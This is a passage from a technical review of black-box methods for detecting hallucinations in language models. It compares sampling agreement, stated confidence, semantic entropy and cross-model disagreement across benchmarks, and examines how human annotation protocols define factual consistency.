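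The table gives AUC-PR for detecting errors. The second dataset, FavaMultiSamples, contains answers to questions on a range of subjects.

| Method | Biography sentences | FavaMultiSamples sentences | Biography facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 72.96 | 21.70 | 65.79 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt variant | 93.60 | 46.91 | 86.18 |
| FactSelfCheck, text variant | 92.45 | 42.80 | 93.41 |
| FactSelfCheck, frequency variant | 88.48 | 48.52 | 87.99 |

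FactSelfCheck has a clear advantage only in the last column, where the method of comparison favours it. SelfCheckGPT does not score individual facts, so each fact receives the average score of the sentences that contain it. GPT-4o labelled the facts.

Scores for individual facts may be more useful than scores for sentences when correcting a text. When GPT-4o rewrote the biographies without hints, 23% of its sentences were factual. This rose to 25% with a list of suspect sentences and to 31% with a list of suspect facts. *FactSelfCheck* chose the thresholds for both lists on the same biographies, so the gains may be smaller on new text. The method also has trouble with short sentences, and if it finds no facts in one, it assigns a score of 0.5.

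### Stated confidence

A user can ask a model to give a confidence score from 0 to 100 with its answer. This requires almost no extra computation, but the score may be only weakly related to how often the model is right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review, concludes that prompting alone does not consistently remove overconfidence.

An overconfident model can still rank its answers well. If it states a confidence of 99 for every correct answer and 95 for every wrong one, its AUROC is a perfect 1, but a user who took the 95 literally would trust answers that are always wrong. A high AUROC therefore shows that the confidence scores are useful for ranking answers, but a user still needs labelled examples to choose a threshold.

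How a model is asked for its confidence also matters. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared six prompts. With three of them, the model gave its confidence along with the answer. The other three used a second call, in which a model read the reasoning and rated the answer. On mathematics, AUROC ranged from 67.6 to 73.8 out of 100, and the second call helped little or not at all.

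### Rankings on small open models

The broadest comparison is OpenHalDet, from June 2026. Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets and four open models (two Llama and two Qwen3) with 3 to 14 billion parameters. All detectors that needed samples used the same five samples. The table shows AUROC averaged over the four models, based on labels from GPT-4o-mini. Lexical similarity measures how much wording the samples share.

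| Method | Question answering | Answers from retrieved documents | Summaries | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 67.2 | 67.4 | 63.1 | 71.7 | 58.4 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 66.6 | 58.1 | 58.6 | 66.0 | 61.7 |
| Lexical similarity | 64.3 | 56.4 | 56.3 | 74.0 | 64.1 |
| Stated confidence | 64.5 | 63.2 | 53.2 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| Semantic entropy (with probabilities) | 61.5 | 57.7 | 53.1 | 55.6 | 61.5 |

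The NLI variant of SelfCheckGPT leads on three of the five tasks, but counting shared words beats it on mathematics and code. None of these scores is high. On question answering, perplexity, a grey-box measure computed from the token probabilities of a single answer, averaged 70.3. The NLI variant scored lower without those probabilities, even with five extra samples and an NLI model.

Semantic entropy did far worse than in its original tests. On mathematics, it was close to guessing for both Llama models, at 50.9 and 51.6. This may be partly because OpenHalDet asked for worked solutions. If two solutions reach the same result by different steps, neither entails the other, so the method would count them as different answers.

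The ranking of the methods also changes with the model. On question answering, stated confidence scored about five points below the NLI variant for Llama 3.1 8B but 1.5 points above it for Qwen3-14B.

In their November audit *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) asked whether such rankings hold for models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. They compressed two models with 3 billion parameters to 4-bit precision and asked each 200 trivia questions. The sampling methods used five samples. A program labelled the answers by matching them with reference answers.

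| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical similarity | 0.836 | 0.873 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 0.723 | 0.856 |
| Token probabilities | 0.718 | 0.887 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 | 0.892 |

Semantic entropy came last on one model and first on the other. Mittal and Mittal report a rank correlation of −0.80 between the two rankings and conclude that the ranking "actively inverts". The evidence for that is weak. Llama answered only 12 questions correctly and Qwen only five, so the uncertainty intervals are wide and overlap. With four detectors, a random order would produce a correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six. It is safer to conclude that the audit found no detector reliably better than the others. Lexical similarity still needs the five samples, but it doesn't need an NLI model and did about as well as the methods that use one.

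### Reasoning models and newer commercial models

None of these comparisons includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or any other current frontier model. The closest evidence comes from open reasoning models and GPT-5.4.

Del and colleagues tested three open models that reason at length before they answer: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. Most of the 17 tasks were multiple choice and the rest had numerical answers, so labelling was easier than for free text. The agreement score is the share of samples that give the most common answer. The confidence score is the average confidence stated in those samples, and the combined score is the mean of the two. The table shows AUROC out of 100.

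| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 68.5 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 81.4 | 78.3 | 72.6 |
| Agreement | 2 | 70.6 | 66.6 | 63.3 |
| Agreement | 8 | 79.4 | 75.5 | 71.3 |
| Both | 2 | 84.2 | 80.2 | 74.9 |
| Both | 8 | 88.4 | 82.0 | 77.0 |

Combining agreement and stated confidence with two samples worked better than using either score alone with eight. With two samples, agreement can only be 1 or 0.5, so it can't rank one unanimous answer above another, but stated confidence can. If both samples answer "1903" with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, the agreement is 1, the average confidence is 0.85 and the combined score is 0.925. Another unanimous answer with an average confidence of 0.6 would score only 0.80.

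Stated confidence scored higher than agreement on average in all three subject areas, but not on every task. With eight samples, agreement scored higher on law (66.8 to 59.4) and competition mathematics (90.0 to 81.7).

Li and colleagues found the opposite, with stated confidence generally performing worse than comparing samples. On Llama 3.2 3B, for example, stated confidence averaged 58.0 over all tasks, while the three sampling methods scored between 67.9 and 69.3. Longer reasoning may make stated confidence more informative, but the studies also used different tasks and prompts, so comparing them can't establish that reasoning caused the difference.

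Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY tested GPT-5.4 and three other models on seven datasets of 30 to 200 examples, with labels from GPT-4.1. They sampled 10 answers to each question, or 20 for the images of handwritten cheques, and grouped them by embedding similarity instead of by entailment. The table compares standard semantic entropy on GPT-5.4 with a graded version that doesn't group answers.

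| Dataset | Standard | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.538 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.623 | 0.629 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 0.624 | 0.668 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.481 | 0.549 |
| Questions on long documents | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 |

The standard version was no better than guessing on four of the seven datasets. Its scores were low because the sampled answers often fell into a single group, which gave the question a score of 0. This happened for 39% to 99% of the questions with hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset.

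The graded results suggest that some of what looked like the model repeating the same errors was different answers being grouped together. Two cheque amounts that differ by one digit have very similar embeddings, so a program with a similarity threshold puts them in the same group. The graded version preserves small differences by computing the entropy from the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix. For two answers with a similarity of 0.95, the scaled eigenvalues are 0.975 and 0.025 and the entropy is 0.12, compared with 0 if the answers are grouped together.

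The graded version was also unreliable, falling to 0.468 for the financial summaries and 0.581 for the cheques on GPT-4.1-mini. The best methods on GPT-5.4 often used token probabilities, which Pawar and colleagues count as black-box information because the API returned them. On every dataset, the leading method's uncertainty interval overlapped with at least one competitor's.

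## When agreement between answers is evidence of truth

Methods that compare a model's answers infer factual correctness from informational consistency. If the answers agree on something, it is probably true. This inference assumes that known facts recur across answers while invented ones vary. SelfCheckGPT makes the same assumption, and *HalluScan* gives it as the reason for its agreement score.

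The level of agreement between a model's answers can be misleading, because the model may repeat a false answer or vary its answer to a question it can answer correctly.

### Agreement and Bayes' rule

Suppose that 70% of a model's claims are true. Another 24% are varying errors, which a new sample repeats with probability 0.2. The other 6% are fixed errors, which a new sample repeats with probability 0.95, the same as for true claims. If all n samples repeat a claim, and the samples are independent for each type of claim, Bayes' rule gives:

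P(true | n repeats) = 0.70 × 0.95ⁿ / (0.70 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.24 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.06 × 0.95ⁿ)

| Samples, all repeating the claim | Probability that the claim is true | Fixed errors as a share of remaining errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.864 | 54% |
| 2 | 0.908 | 85% |
| 5 | 0.921 | 99.8% |

The probability that a claim is true never exceeds 0.70 / 0.76, or 0.921, however many samples agree. Two samples are enough to remove most of the varying errors, but further samples can't separate fixed errors from true claims, because both recur equally often.

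Ignoring fixed errors leads to far too much confidence. In this example, a new sample repeats an error 35% of the time on average. Someone who applied that average to every error would calculate a 0.997 probability that an answer is true after five samples agreed with it. SelfCheckGPT's Bayesian formula has the same weakness.

Agreement can also become less useful as a model improves. If varying errors fall from 24% to 4% of claims and fixed errors stay at 6%, then 90% of claims are true. Five agreeing samples raise the probability that a claim is true only from 90% to 94%.

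### Self-consistent errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (*Too Consistent to Detect*, 2025) found that errors do change in roughly this way as models grow. They define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer, produced at temperature 0, that has the same meaning as every further sample. They drew 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 and counted two answers as equivalent if each entailed the other.

Nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, were tested on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between repeated answers, but the number of self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about the same or rose slightly. These models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current frontier models.

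The definition is strict because an error that a model repeats 95% of the time would appear in all 15 samples only 46% of the time. The count therefore leaves out many errors that would pass a check with five samples. On the other hand, a temperature of 0.5 makes answers vary less than the temperature of 1 used in many other studies.

The table shows the range of AUROC over four models and two datasets.

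| Method | Self-consistent errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Probability the model gives to its answer being true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

The result in the first row is partly true by definition. Semantic entropy measures disagreement, and Tan and colleagues selected these errors because the samples agreed. Semantic entropy can even do worse than guessing, because some correct answers vary a little and so get higher entropy than the errors. The other rows are more informative because those methods don't compare samples, yet they still have more trouble with self-consistent errors.

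Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, tried to remove the circular part of this comparison. They drew three samples per question from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, and two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which start with masked text and fill it in over many steps. They counted a question as a hallucination if none of the three samples contained the right answer. They called the error "Ghost" if at least two samples gave the same wrong answer, and "Flickering" otherwise. In one Ghost error, LLaDA answered "baseball" three times when asked which sport the footballer Masahito Noto plays.

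Disagreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96 for detecting Flickering errors and 0.34 to 0.55 for Ghost errors. Darshan and colleagues acknowledge that this gap is largely built in, because they had also used agreement to sort the errors into these groups. They therefore kept the groups but scored the full responses by how many words they shared and how similar their embeddings were. The gap, originally 0.35 to 0.46, shrank to 0.13 to 0.29 with shared words and 0.08 to 0.26 with embeddings, but it remained in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

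Those scores came from the same three samples that had defined the groups. A stricter test on LLaDA used 18 samples for each of 50 questions per dataset, nine to sort the errors and nine to score them. The gap in shared words was 0.31 on TriviaQA, 0.14 on HotpotQA and 0.07 on PopQA. For embeddings, the PopQA gap was only 0.02. Repeated errors seem harder to detect, but how much harder depends on the questions.

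Ghost errors were also common, making up 59% to 77% of errors for LLaDA, Qwen and Llama, but only 16% to 30% for Dream. These shares depend heavily on how a program matches answers. When the researchers required two answers to entail each other before counting them as a match, LLaDA's share on PopQA fell from 65% to 20%. One of their Ghost examples from Llama is a refusal, "cannot determine", repeated three times.

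Even so, these figures suggest that the 6% of fixed errors in the Bayesian example may be too low. Llama had no right answer to 29% of the TriviaQA questions and, under the entailment rule, repeated a wrong answer on 41% of those. If these behaved like fixed errors, agreement could raise the probability that an answer is right to at most about 0.86. On HotpotQA, Llama had no right answer to 71% of the questions and repeated a wrong answer on 37% of those, so the ceiling would be about 0.52. Agreement would still be evidence there, because it could raise the probability from 0.29 to about 0.52, but almost half of the unanimous answers would be wrong.

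*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured a similar error rate directly on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, using 50 samples per question at temperature 1. On 77% of the cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, and 48% of these high-agreement answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but no less accurate. It reached that level of agreement on 62% of the cases, and 36% of those answers were wrong.

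In a separate comparison, the error rate among GPT-4.1 mini's high-agreement answers fell from 39% when it answered directly to 28% when it reasoned step by step. Ding also found that some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When the order changed on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer kept the same content only 35% of the time. Agreement on a letter can therefore reflect the option's position rather than its content.

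Whether agreement is evidence of truth also depends on the type of question. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) compared TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, with Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. Accuracy was about 25% to 30% on both, but the errors on TruthfulQA mostly persisted when the prompt format changed. On Med-HALT, changing the format altered the answers to more than half the questions, although overall accuracy hardly changed. Checking for disagreement should therefore work better on Med-HALT than on TruthfulQA, where a false answer may be common in the training text.

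Researchers have not established why some errors recur. Tan and colleagues suggest that misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training may cause them, but did not test either explanation. Darshan and colleagues found that the popularity of a question's subject did not predict Ghost errors on PopQA.

### Whether a second model helps

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) argues for using a second model because it may disagree with a false answer even when the first model is certain of it. Tan and colleagues offer some support for this, finding that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

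In the Bayesian example, suppose a second model repeats 9.6% of the fixed errors and 80% of the true claims. A claim that passes many samples from the first model and that the second model repeats is true with probability 0.99, above the ceiling of 0.921.

The 9.6% figure probably overstates how well a second model works. It leaves out questions on which Llama gave the same wrong answer in most samples but not all. It also doesn't show how often Llama was right on the other 90.4%. In the comparison of LLaDA and Dream, LLaDA made Ghost errors on 275 shared questions. Dream gave the right answer at least once on only 27 of these, repeated a wrong answer on 67, and varied its wrong answers on 181. A second model can therefore help detect a possible error without being able to correct it.

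Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn the comparison into a score:

disagreement within = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

disagreement across = 1 − average similarity between its answers and other models' answers

extra disagreement = disagreement across − disagreement within

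Suppose a model always dates Curie's physics prize to 1908, one other model agrees, and three others say 1903. If identical answers have a similarity of 1 and different answers 0, the disagreement within the model is 0 and the disagreement across models is 0.75, so the extra disagreement is 0.75.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. Using two answers from each model detected errors better than using ten answers from one model, even though the total number of answers was the same. The extra disagreement between models separated right answers from wrong ones best when a model's own answers varied least, which is when samples from a single model are least useful.

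The main objection to treating agreement as evidence of truth is that different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. Errors were more strongly correlated between more accurate models, even when the models came from different companies.

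This is consistent with the 9.6% figure because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. If the second model is wrong on half of the first model's fixed errors, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it repeats 30% of the fixed errors. In the Bayesian example, an answer that both models agree on would then have a 0.97 probability of being correct. A second model still helps, but the chance of error is about three times as high as with the 9.6% figure.

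Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate how often models agree on a wrong answer, since there are only a few wrong options and some are written to be tempting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong on one legal test, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

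Models also share errors when they write freely. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined model-written code that refers to software components that do not exist. More than one model invented the same component in 55% of the cases involving modules and 25% of the others. Two models are unlikely to invent the same name by chance, so these errors probably have a common source.

There is little evidence on newer models. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both wrong on 12 and chose the same wrong option on six, which was not significantly more than expected by chance. Each model tended to repeat the shared errors in most of its own samples.

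### Choosing the second model

A different model isn't necessarily a better check. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that judge whether given claims are true. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

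Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, this overlap rises to 9.8%. Choosing a second model that is less similar to the first might lower the correlation to 0.26, which would reduce the overlap to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but choosing a second model that accepts only 10% of false claims would reduce it to 6.3%.

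Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 open models from five families. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states to judge each claim. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The family comparison did not use the models' text outputs, so the results may not apply exactly to black-box checks.

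Tan and colleagues' results also suggest that the second model's ability matters more than its family. They trained classifiers on the internal states of a second model as it read answers by Qwen2.5-7B, and combined them with a classifier for Qwen2.5-7B itself. On self-consistent errors in science questions, the AUROC was 0.836 with a small Qwen as the second model and 0.845 with a small Llama. With models of 70 billion parameters or more, it was 0.869 for Qwen and 0.879 for Llama. Changing the family therefore raised the AUROC by about 0.01, while using a much larger model raised it by more than 0.03.

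Researchers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models to judge both "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both sentences, they share an error, because one of the sentences must be false. The test misses cases in which both models accept the false sentence and reject the true one. After an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, the test caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their text outputs, depending on the dataset.

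### Disagreement about known facts

In the Bayesian example, one sample that fails to repeat a claim lowers the probability that the claim is true from 0.70 to 0.15. That drop depends on true claims recurring 95% of the time. If true claims and fixed errors recurred only 60% of the time, one such sample would lower the probability only to 0.56.

A high temperature is one reason a known fact might not recur in every sample. In the earlier example with invented scores for the year of Curie's physics prize, the chance that five samples all say 1903 is 90% at temperature 0.5, 40% at temperature 1 and 7% at temperature 2.

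Lowering the temperature has the opposite problem, because it can make a guess look like knowledge. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives one wrong year a probability of 60% and another wrong year 40%. Five samples will all give the more likely year 8% of the time, but at temperature 0.2 they will do so 54% of the time. An agreement score therefore needs testing at the temperature people will use.

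The wording of a question can also change the answer. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues tested this in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023), using a corrected version of the prompts from Elazar and colleagues. LLaMA-65B got 75% of the facts right under the standard wording, but only 43% right under every wording. Atlas, a 330-million-parameter model that looks up passages in Wikipedia, gave slightly more consistent answers than LLaMA-65B. Models were less consistent when the wording was unnatural, as in "died at Edinburgh".

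Newer models have the same problem, to different degrees. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reword questions in ways that keep the meaning but cause wrong answers. They used only questions that the model under test had answered correctly, and turned off random sampling so that any change in the answer would come from the wording. Each cell below gives the share of questions that the model got wrong after one rewording, followed by the share it got wrong after at least one of five rewordings.

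| Model | SimpleQuestions | PopQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% / 71% | 37% / 81% | 55% / 87% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 35% / 71% | 38% / 82% | 48% / 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38% / 50% | 50% / 65% | 42% / 55% |
| GPT-5 | 10% / 26% | 8% / 18% | 6% / 15% |

Ordinary users would probably see fewer failures, because the rewordings were meant to be difficult. Some rewordings may also have changed the question. On TruthfulQA, a language model rated 87% of them as keeping the original meaning, while human annotators who checked a sample put the figure at 83%. Such changes matter little when the failure rate is 48%, but they could explain much of GPT-5's 6% rate.

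A correct first answer doesn't prove that the model knew the fact, since it may have guessed. Ganesh and colleagues argue that a correct answer that changes with the prompt deserves as much caution as a wrong one. However, a training experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests that models often do know the fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on reworded questions from SimpleQuestions and tested it on PopQA. The share of questions it answered correctly under every wording rose from 3.8% to 8.1%, while the share it answered correctly under at least one wording fell from 24.3% to 23.0%. The model became more consistent without appearing to learn new facts.

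Asking a question in several ways helps find unstable answers, but it doesn't reveal errors that the model repeats each time. In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) give the example of a model that names Marrakesh, instead of Rabat, as the capital of Morocco in both English and German.

Finally, a question may have several right answers. Four countries border Greece. A model that knows all four and picks one at random will give the same answer twice only 25% of the time, hardly more often than the varying errors match in the Bayesian example. Right answers can also overlap, like Glasgow and Scotland in the list of possible birthplaces that Hagström and colleagues used. Comparing models doesn't solve this, and Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement between models was most informative on tasks with a single correct answer.

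## Why human annotators supply the definition, and how they judge

Novikova and colleagues observe that researchers often don't specify what they mean by factual consistency and use human annotations in place of a definition. In such a study, an output is consistent if the annotators labelled it consistent. The meaning of the term then depends on the instructions the annotators received, how they interpreted those instructions, and the rule for combining their labels into one.

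Letting annotators supply the definition is partly a shortcut, but definitions of faithfulness also depend on the word "support", and it is hard to write rules for when a text supports a claim. For example, given the source "Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics," a reader could accept all four of these claims, but each requires something different from the reader.

| Claim | What the reader has to do |
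|---|---|
| Curie was a joint winner of the physics prize in 1903 | Recognise a paraphrase |
| At least two people won the 1903 physics prize | Infer it from "shared" |
| A woman had won a Nobel Prize by 1904 | Know that Marie is usually a woman's name |
| She won it in 1903 | Find out from earlier text who "she" is and what "it" is |

Most people would accept the first claim. The third is less clear, because the source doesn't state that Curie was a woman. A strict annotator could reject it, while someone reading normally might not notice the omission. A rule about names would settle this case but not others, such as claims that involve a nickname or a sum.

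When a study uses annotators' labels in place of a definition, readers need to see the annotators' instructions to know what it measured. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) point out in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* that human evaluations differed from paper to paper and that detailed, reusable instructions were unavailable. They wrote a formal definition and published their guidelines with it.

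### Attribution to identified sources

Rashkin and colleagues call a sentence attributable to identified sources if it meets four conditions:

1. The system supplies a source, P, along with the sentence. P might be one paragraph from Wikipedia.
2. A reader can interpret the sentence in its context.
3. The sentence has an explicature that is a standalone statement. An explicature is a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but makes sense without the earlier conversation.
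4. "A generic hearer will, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm" that the explicature is true according to P.

In the main example, a user asks what George Harrison's first solo album was and then how old he was when it came out. The system answers, "he was 25 years old". The explicature is "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". "George Harrison was 25 years old" would not be enough, because it omits when he was that age. The source gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968. The hearer has to work out his age, but can then accept that he was 25 according to the source.

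Rashkin and colleagues' definition of attribution does not require the source to be right, and they leave the source's quality to a separate check. Attribution is therefore a form of faithfulness rather than factual correctness.

The fourth condition states precisely what to test but leaves the judgement to a reader, because it doesn't specify what a generic hearer knows or how confident the hearer must be. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the hearer must know that these three films make up the trilogy. The hearer must also assume that the second and third times are for the theatrical editions, since the source says this only of the first. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators' judgements will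 vary with their cultural background and expertise.

Annotators answered two yes-or-no questions, so they did not have to apply the formal definition. They answered the first without seeing the source. For summaries, it was "Is all of the information relayed by the system summary interpretable to you?" If they answered yes, they saw the source and decided whether it fully supported all the information in the output. Their instructions were to put "according to the news article" in front of the summary and check whether the result was accurate. Misleading wording, missing context and small changes of detail all counted as failures.

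Hiding the source at first made the annotators stricter about unclear text. With the source in view, they might have used it to work out what a vague pronoun meant and then overlooked the vagueness. The first question can change the results considerably, because the attribution score covers only the outputs that annotators can interpret. A small T5 model with no training for the task scored 82.6% for attribution, and a trained version scored 87.9%. But annotators could interpret only 43% of the first model's answers, compared with 99% of the trained version's. Out of all answers, about 36% of the first model's were both interpretable and attributable, compared with about 87% of the trained version's.

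### How the annotators learned to judge

Nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, India, rated the outputs. Five judged each output, and the majority decided its label. The annotators began with a pilot of 50 to 100 items and wrote a reason for every rating. Rashkin and colleagues read the reasons, corrected common mistakes and revised the instructions. They also ruled on difficult cases that the annotators had collected, and added the recurring ones to the guidelines. The working definition therefore came from many small decisions that are not in the formal definition.

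The annotators' labels seem to have depended on the source. In one test, they judged 87% to 88% of the trained T5 models' interpretable answers attributable when the models had seen the document, but only 22% to 25% when they had not.

Rashkin and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles Cohen's kappa but works with any number of annotators and with rating scales:

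α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The table shows results for news summaries and conversational answers. For the comparison with experts, two of the researchers independently labelled 50 examples of each kind, then agreed on a label for each example.

| Question | Text | Pairs of annotators who agreed | Alpha among annotators | Alpha with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
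| Can you interpret it? | Summaries | 80% | 0.46 | −0.04 |
| Can you interpret it? | Answers | 96% | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Does the source support it? | Summaries | 89% | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Does the source support it? | Answers | 89% | 0.76 | 0.54 |

The annotators generally agreed with each other more than with the experts, who tended to be stricter. In one case, the annotators accepted an output that named a charity fund John Mayer had created, but the experts did not, since the supporting sentence in the document called him only "mayer". Neither reading is plainly wrong, and the definition doesn't settle whether a generic hearer would assume that this was the same Mayer. The shared training may have taught the annotators to resolve such cases in the same way, which would raise their agreement without making their reading correct.

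### Marked words and three-way labels

An older protocol, which Maynez and colleagues used in 2020, required more detailed judgements. They gave annotators 500 BBC articles, each with four machine-written summaries and one by a journalist. Three people read each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs, marked the words that the article didn't support and classified each marked span as intrinsic or extrinsic. The researchers had trained the annotators in two pilot studies and told them firmly not to let the quality of the writing affect their judgement.

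A summary counted as hallucinated if all three annotators marked at least one word in common. Even by this strict rule, 73% to 79% of the machine-written summaries were hallucinated, depending on the system, and 77% of the journalists' summaries were too. The journalists often included true background information that wasn't in the article.

In a second study, annotators judged whether the 1,869 hallucinated machine-written summaries were true. They could consult the article, Wikipedia and Google Search. Their instructions were to label any summary that contradicted the article as not factual. If an article misprinted the year of Curie's prize as 1904, a summary that gave the correct year, 1903, would count as not factual. Anyone who uses these labels to measure factual correctness also adopts that rule.

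Maynez and colleagues left the journalists' summaries out of the second study because they were "presumably factual". The guess is reasonable, but it means nobody checked the background information that made so many of these summaries count as hallucinated.

Annotators agreed more on truth than on support. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.88 to 0.91 for truth and 0.67 to 0.73 for the marked words. Marking support was harder, since annotators had to choose exact words and sort them into categories, while judging truth required only one verdict of true or false. Still, it may often be easier to agree that a statement is false than on which words an article supports.

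The annotation for *SelfCheckGPT* was simpler. Manakul and colleagues had each sentence of the GPT-3 biographies put into one of three classes:

- Major inaccurate, with a value of 1, if the sentence is entirely hallucinated and unrelated to the topic.
- Minor inaccurate, with a value of 0.5, if it contains some false information but is related to the topic.
- Accurate, with a value of 0.

Annotators labelled 39.9% of the 1,908 sentences major inaccurate, 33.1% minor inaccurate and 27.0% accurate. The label definitions don't clearly cover sentences that are on topic but completely false. "Curie shared the 1908 Nobel Prize in Literature" is still about Curie and her prizes, so an annotator could reasonably call it either major or minor inaccurate. This may be one reason kappa rose from 0.595 to 0.748 when Manakul and colleagues merged the two inaccurate classes.

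Two people labelled only 201 of the sentences, about a tenth. When they disagreed, Manakul and colleagues used the worse label. Each of the other sentences has a label from only one person. Manakul and colleagues call human judgement "somewhat subjective" and average the sentence labels in each passage to reduce the noise.

The rule for combining labels can matter as much as the annotators. Suppose some proportion of all possible annotators would flag a borderline item, and a study picks its annotators at random. The table shows how often each rule would flag the item.

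| Rule | 30% would flag it | 50% would flag it | 70% would flag it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three annotators (Maynez and colleagues) | 3% | 13% | 34% |
| At least three of five (Rashkin and colleagues) | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| At least one of two (Manakul and colleagues, for the 201 sentences) | 51% | 75% | 91% |

An item that divides annotators evenly is thus six times as likely to count as an error under the last rule as under the first. A comparison of error rates from two studies needs to account for the rule each one used, even if both gave their annotators the same instructions.

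### Averaging Bias

Many benchmarks give each summary a single human label. Researchers usually assume that annotators applied the strict rule, under which one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption in *Averaging Bias* (August 2026). They suspected that annotators accept summaries that are mostly right, because checking every sentence of a long text is hard and people rely on an overall impression instead.

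The benchmarks had no sentence labels, so Zhang and colleagues used five open language models as judges. Each judge labelled every sentence as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0). The minimum of these labels follows the strict rule, and the mean gives partial credit. They tested whether the human label correlates better with the minimum or the mean.

If the judge never makes a mistake and the annotators are strict, the minimum matches the human label exactly and wins. A judge that makes mistakes hurts the minimum more, because one false alarm changes it from 1 to 0. Suppose every summary has three sentences, the source supports each sentence with a probability of 0.8, and the annotators are perfectly strict. The formulas in *Averaging Bias* then give these correlations:

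| Judge's error rate per sentence | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 15% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.46 |

If the judge's error rate is 20%, the mean wins even though the annotators did nothing wrong. The test is therefore valid only if that rate is below a threshold, about 15% here.

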